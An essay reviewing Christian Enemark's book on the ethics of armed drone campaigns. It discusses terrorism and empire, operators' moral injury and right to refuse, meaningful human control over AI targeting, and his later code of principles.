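Several other scholars conclude that the campaign in Pakistan was terrorism. Many people in the tribal areas lived in daily fear because a missile seemed able to strike anywhere, at any time. *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent* makes a careful case that this view should be taken seriously. It points to the deliberate and systematic use of inherently flawed targeting techniques, and to the trauma of living under constant drone flights. If a government keeps using methods that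 it knows will kill and frighten the wrong people, it is hard to separate what it intends from what it merely foresees.

Enemark defines terrorism as deliberate violence against civilians for a political end. Strikes may terrify civilians without targeting them, and he finds little evidence that the United States targeted them. The main exception is reports of "double-tap" strikes, in which a second missile hit people who had come to help the wounded. He thinks these strikes could in theory count as terrorism, since someone giving first aid isn't threatening the United States at that moment, but the reports are too few to characterise the whole campaign.

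He is probably right about the killings. The fear is harder to dismiss, because the campaign worked partly by frightening people. Officials wanted militants to feel hunted and could not frighten only them. Still, the neighbours' fear was a harm that officials foresaw and accepted, unless they also wanted to frighten the neighbours, and there seems to be no evidence that they did.

The comparison with empire has more historical basis. After the First World War, Britain's Royal Air Force bombed rebellious districts in Iraq and along the North-West Frontier, in what is now Pakistan, because this seemed cheaper than sending soldiers. Shala Cachelin, in *The U.S. drone programme, imperial air power*, argues that the American drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas is a modern form of the same practice, with roots in racist and Orientalist ideas. According to Lavallée (2021), in *Book review*,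 Max Brookman-Byrne drew a similar comparison for Yemen and Somalia in *Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a 2021 collection that Enemark edited.

Enemark accepts that American drone strikes resemble British air power in Iraq, but he does not conclude that they are imperialistic. He uses the political scientist Michael Doyle's definition of empire as one state's control over the "effective political sovereignty" of another society, and assumes that imperialistic violence is used to acquire resources and remake the way people live. British air power helped Britain extract oil from Iraq and govern the country. American drones over Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia served neither purpose, and they suited a government that did not want to rule other societies.

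Enemark's assumption about acquisition and reform goes beyond Doyle's definition, which mentions only control. He also draws his evidence mainly from Iraq and Sudan, although the North-West Frontier is the closer comparison. If Britain mainly wanted to keep that frontier quiet and cared little about its wealth or improvement, the American campaign was more like the British one than he allows. He could still argue that killing suspects from the air falls short of controlling a society's politics, which is a better argument than pointing to the absence of plunder.

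### Quasi-imperialistic violence

Enemark calls the campaign "quasi-imperialistic" violence. A foreign power exerts a limited form of domination over a population, with no planned end, to manage risks to itself, and takes no responsibility for that population's welfare. An occupying power would have to keep people safe and provide basic services, but a state that only flies drones overhead avoids these duties and their cost. He judges such violence unjust because, as it continues, it becomes unnecessary, excessively harmful and eventually indiscriminate.

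The objection about time is that a killing outside war must be justified by a need to act now. In 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder argued that whether a threat is imminent depends partly on the "window of opportunity to act" and the harm that missing it would cause. Enemark replies that striking long before an attack rules out other ways of preventing it. Holder's argument has some force when a known bomber is about to disappear, because today may be the last chance to stop him. But officials can hardly judge that this is their last chance without knowing who the man is and something about his plans.

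Enemark begins his argument about harm by questioning the benefits of the strikes. Most of the dead were reportedly low-level fighters, and suspects who are killed can't be questioned about their accomplices. Informants may denounce personal enemies, and local governments may exaggerate a threat to get American help. He weighs these benefits against the harm to innocent people, and thinks the violence becomes more disproportionate the longer it lasts. But if each strike prevented more harm than it caused, a thousand such strikes would too, so time alone wouldn't have this effect. His argument works only if the benefits shrink or the strikes create new enemies. Enemark suggests that they do create enemies, but admits that the long-term balance of harm and benefit has been difficult to determine.

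Enemark calls the violence "eventually" indiscriminate because a government with years of experience knows that it will keep killing innocent people, even if it never aims at them. Someone may walk into view when it is too late to steer the missile away. But armies and police forces also know that they will kill some innocent people by mistake over many years, and this doesn't make everything they do indiscriminate. Enemark is more convincing about negligence. A government that knows about repeated mistakes has a duty to reduce them, and it is hard to learn from mistakes without finding out who died. Obama required "near-certainty" in 2013 that a strike would harm no civilians, but the United States considered careful investigations on the ground infeasible, and in 2019 the Trump administration stopped publishing estimates of the dead.

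The negligence standard comes from the philosopher David Rodin's article "Terrorism without Intention". Enemark declines to call the campaign terrorism without evidence of intent, but he uses Rodin's standard to condemn it. The two positions are compatible, and they suggest that he disagrees with the writers who call it terrorism more about the term than about what is wrong with the campaign.

### Whether Enemark keeps his own rule

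Enemark wants people to classify violence before they judge it, and he notes that "terrorism" has a condemnation built in. "Quasi-imperialistic" has some of the same fault, since few people would defend an imperialistic policy and the prefix hardly makes the word neutral. His description of the violence is better than the name, because whether a campaign has a planned end and whether the state looks after the people under its drones are mostly questions of fact. But he treats the lack of an end as essential to this kind of violence and then derives all three injustices from it. It is hard to see how quasi-imperialistic violence could be just in the way that a war can be. "Open-ended foreign drone campaign" would describe the same thing without implying a verdict.

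Enemark says that the strikes aren't law enforcement, yet he judges them by necessity, proportionality and discrimination, which he says apply "by default" because everyone has a right to life. His chapter in the 2021 collection refers to only "two moralities of state violence", one for war and one for peacetime, though these principles could look like a third, similar to the mixture of war and police rules that Ford wants. The most consistent reading is that the right to life governs all state killing outside war, and that police rules are its most familiar application.

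On that reading, the new label doesn't change which rules apply. If a strike isn't war, the right to life protects its target, whether the strike is quasi-imperialistic, terroristic or something else. According to Lavallée, Enemark also recommended in the 2021 collection that people treat drone violence as non-war when they are unsure, to reduce arbitrary killings. This advice is sensible, but it asks people to choose a classification for its consequences, which Enemark's own rule forbids. Callamard chose a classification this way in the Soleimani case.

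Enemark and vim's advocates disagree about fewer strikes than their argument over names suggests. Enemark's principles and Ford's could both permit a drone crew to fire on a man driving a truck bomb towards a crowded market with no police nearby. They would disagree about a man who has bombed markets before and will probably do it again, but is at home today. Ford could permit a strike if nobody can safely arrest the man, because he accepts a record of unjust killing, with good reason to expect more, as grounds for lethal force. Enemark would not, because no attack is imminent. Ford's rule might save people in the market, but it would also expose more people to officials' mistakes about who the bomber is. Officials have already run a campaign in which they approved the killing of people they couldn't name, so Enemark's caution seems the better policy.

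## Drone operators, AI control and the book's reception

Before an American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, members of a US military drone unit reportedly refused to do it because they thought it illegal to kill an American without trial. Their commander lost the post and the CIA took over the job, according to an anonymous drone pilot quoted in *On Killing Remotely* (2021) by Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer. Enemark opens his fifth chapter with this story, and turns from what states may do to how killing affects the people who do it for them. His concepts of tele-intimate and devolved violence describe the way people kill with drones rather than their reasons for doing so.

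### Watching and killing

A large drone has two operators, who sit side by side. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires the missile, while the sensor operator works the camera and keeps a laser on the target as the missile falls. They mostly watch. When they support troops under fire, they may see the enemy only briefly, but before a planned killing they can watch one man for days, weeks or months. Afterwards they keep watching and see the body parts and the family's grief, whereas artillery crews, Enemark points out, usually only assume that they have killed someone.

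An operator who kills in this tele-intimate way risks moral injury, the lasting harm people can suffer when they violate their own sense of right and wrong. Enemark is concerned with guilt and shame so severe that people feel they have betrayed themselves. A soldier who accidentally kills a civilian may feel this way even without breaking the laws of war.

Enemark connects post-traumatic stress disorder, a clinical diagnosis, with a loss of safety. Moral injury is an ethical idea, not a diagnosis. The psychologist Rachel MacNair found in 2002 that, in people who had killed, guilt and the symptoms of post-traumatic stress could each occur without the other. An operator who was never in danger could therefore be tormented by a killing without being ill. If a military treats all such distress as illness, it can dismiss an operator's moral objection to a strike as a symptom.

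Enemark offers three reasons why drone operators may be especially vulnerable. One is that their cameras show them the people below. Dave Grossman argued in *On Killing* that distance makes killing easier, as it did for bomber crews in the Second World War, but those crews couldn't see the people they were bombing. Drone operators have described watching people drink tea, do laundry and go to evening prayers. Some try to resist the effect of seeing people this way. Michael Haas, a former airman, recalled that operators labelled children "terrorists in training".

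Operators also go home after their shifts. An operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada can kill a person on another continent and then drive back to a family in the suburbs of Las Vegas, where killing is a crime. A soldier abroad makes that transition once, at the end of a deployment. Many operators are also in no physical danger, and warriors have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because they might be killed. In 1991 some American pilots disliked bombing Iraqi troops who were retreating from Kuwait, and one compared it to "shooting fish in a barrel". Mutual risk seems more convincing as an explanation of how killing feels than as a test of whether a strike is war, because an operator's safety can affect the first without changing the second.

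The evidence that many operators suffer moral injury is thin. Enemark relies mainly on interviews, journalism and comparisons with soldiers and executioners. He admits that military secrecy makes cases hard to count, that the few former operators who speak publicly may not be typical, and that he is explaining why drone killing could "in theory" be injurious. In 2020 an expert medical group told the British Ministry of Defence that moral injury was a possible risk and recommended further study. Other operators are proud of their work, particularly when they protect troops, and some British crews see themselves as guardians.

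Enemark also suggests that the risk is greater when a killing is hard to classify as war or law enforcement. This is plausible, since people who kill for a state often take comfort in having followed the rules, and they can't do that if they don't know which rules apply. The al-Awlaki story doesn't quite show this, though. The operators who refused thought the case was a matter for the criminal courts and disagreed with a president who had decided otherwise, so they weren't confused about how to classify it. The suggestion is also hard to test, because the strikes that are hardest to classify, on individuals far from any fighting, tend to follow the longest periods of watching. If the crews suffer more after these strikes, it may be because they had come to know the man they were watching.

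### The right to refuse

The philosopher Bradley Strawser has argued that a state shouldn't expose its forces to unnecessary risk, and so should use drones wherever they work as well as crewed aircraft. Enemark replies that an employer who protects its crews from being killed must also address the harm that killing may do to them. Creech Air Force Base reportedly requires operators to contact a psychologist each time they use a weapon, and both the United States and Britain have placed chaplains with drone units. Enemark doubts that these measures are enough, partly because religious guidance will reach fewer people as societies become more secular.

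Enemark would give operators more freedom to refuse strikes. He takes up a proposal by Janina Dill, a scholar of the laws of war, for "conscientious objection on a strike-by-strike basis". Commanders would have to respect refusals and honour as courageous an operator who holds back when a killing feels wrong, even if everyone else watching disagrees. As a partial precedent, members of British Reaper crews have reportedly refused to fire when civilians might die. He thinks operators can have the most freedom to refuse when no friendly forces need immediate protection.

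Enemark does not want to eliminate the risk of moral injury, because an operator with an uneasy conscience may spare someone's life. It is unclear how often this would happen. When the military unit refused to kill al-Awlaki, the CIA killed him anyway, so the refusal protected the operators but not their target. A right to refuse also does not help an operator who was confident when firing and began to have doubts only after seeing the dead man's children.

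### Which functions humans must keep

A government could also spare its operators by giving more of their work to AI. Enemark calls this "devolving" violence, by analogy with how the British government has handed some powers to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland while keeping others. AI can handle takeoff, navigation and landing without raising serious moral problems. Armed forces also have reasons to devolve the "critical" functions of selecting a target and firing at it, because drone crews are scarce, machines can react faster than people, satellite links can fail, and cameras collect more footage than analysts can easily handle.

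The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could act more ethically than soldiers on the battlefield, and supporters of this view point out that AI wouldn't kill out of fear or anger. Enemark answers that AI cannot be a moral agent. Software may detect the shape of a rifle, but telling an enemy from a civilian means judging who is carrying it and why. Proportionality means weighing lives against military objectives, and the two have no common unit. A human can also show mercy to an enemy the rules allow them to kill. If AI killed the wrong person, there might be nobody to blame, because punishing a machine makes no sense and the people who designed or deployed it may have been unable to predict what it would do.

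Enemark's argument about judgement has become weaker since the book came out, because AI models can now describe a scene and give reasons for thinking that a man with a rifle is a hunter or a guard. He would presumably say that this still isn't judgement, because AI has no lived experience. But people living under drones may care more about whether the decision is right than about who or what makes it. His argument about responsibility is stronger, since someone should have to answer for wrongful deaths even if AI causes fewer of them than humans do.

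Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, in an expert group under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Enemark, whose account goes up to about 2021, says that disagreement over the word "autonomous" often delayed the discussions. The United States applied the word to any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Britain reserved it for systems that can understand "higher-level intent", which would seem to exclude every system that existed at the time.

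Enemark therefore prefers to ask whether a weapon is under meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2014. He takes this to mean that humans control its critical functions and have time to intervene. They must not trust the AI too much or treat it as a person, and it must be fair to blame them if something goes wrong. Engineers must build these limits into the system, so that nobody can hand over control by flicking a switch.

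Having a human present is not enough. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system have failed to override it when it mistook friendly forces for enemies, probably because they trusted it too much. Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate are not enough either. Israel's Harpy, which Enemark compares to a flying mine, searches a set area for enemy radar and crashes into any it finds. Its operators may be unable to call it off if people come near the radar.

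### Red lights and green lights

How much control is enough depends on the target, the purpose and the setting. Enemark distinguishes two arrangements. Under a "red light", the AI can select a target and fire unless a human stops it. Under a "green light", it can only recommend a target, and nothing happens until a human decides to go ahead. His verdicts cover fifteen combinations:

| Setting and target | To attack | To protect the drone | To protect people in immediate danger |
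|---|---|---|---|
| War, few bystanders, object | Red light | Red light | Red light |
| War, few bystanders, human | Green light | Green light | Red light, with more time to intervene |
| War, many bystanders, object | Green light | Red light, with more time to intervene | Red light |
| War, many bystanders, human | Never | Green light | Green light |
| Law enforcement, human | Never | Never | Green light |

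Suppose a missile is heading for a friendly pilot over the open sea, and an armed drone is flying alongside. Enemark would let the drone's AI identify the missile and shoot it down unless a human intervenes. Now suppose a man in a city is about to kill a hostage. Shooting him would also save a life, but the target is human and the setting is law enforcement, so police officers must decide that he is the right target and that only lethal force will stop him. Enemark would then let AI control, at most, the precise timing of the shot, if that would be safer for bystanders.

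Enemark's verdicts on human targets among many bystanders are harder to defend. He forbids AI-assisted attacks in these settings even if a human approves them, partly because images can take several seconds to reach a distant operator. The same delay affects drone strikes that involve no AI, which he does not forbid. A better reason for the ban is that operators may defer to the software. But then it is odd that he allows AI-assisted killing among many bystanders to save the drone. Under his rules, an operator could accept the software's advice to kill a man shooting at an empty aircraft, but not to kill a commander planning to attack a village next week. Enemark warns against valuing drones too highly, but he does not rule out the killing.

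### Reviews and later principles

The book seems to have had only one review, *Moralities of Drone Violence by Christian Enemark* (2024), a five-page piece that the *Journal of Military Ethics* put online that January. In an endorsement for the publisher, the philosopher Seumas Miller, whose own work the book draws on, called Enemark's set of analyses "comprehensive, empirically informed and distinctive". The most serious objections to Enemark's approach, such as McMahan's, come from writing that wasn't about this book.

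In *Towards an armed drone code of ethics*, a policy brief from the University of Southampton, Enemark has since used his arguments to propose eight model principles that go beyond international law. The Royal Australian Air Force's *A Code of Ethics for Drone Users* also argues for a code and encourages people outside government to help decide its contents.

In November 2023 Enemark published *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, a set of five principles for armed forces, on the website E-International Relations. The Operator Discretion principle would formally allow an operator to refuse a killing that they "reasonably" believe to be wrong. This is narrower than the book's praise for anyone who holds back because a killing feels wrong. The reasonableness requirement gives commanders a standard for judging refusals, but also a way to reject them. The Human Agency principle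 repeats most of the book's conditions for meaningful human control, but not its warning against treating AI as a person. High Transparency would require governments to disclose where, why and how they use armed drones, as far as security allows.

Under another principle, Combined Arms, states could use armed drones only together with ground troops or crewed ships or aircraft. Enemark hopes this would make governments more reluctant to resort to force. Combined Arms conflicts with Strawser's principle if the crews aren't needed for the mission, although Enemark could say that the risk is necessary to restrain the government. A state might also comply by sending a crewed aircraft that no enemy could reach.

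Urgent Other-Defence is the most demanding of the five. It would allow armed forces to use an armed drone only to protect people who face an immediate threat of serious harm. In the book, Enemark allows eleven of the twelve wartime combinations in the table, and the new principle would rule out seven of these, because in those cases the drone would be either attacking or protecting only itself. It would also bring the rules for drones in war close to those for the police. The rules for war would still permit more harm to bystanders, but a military following the principle would seldom need to know whether it was at war to decide whether it could kill someone with a drone.
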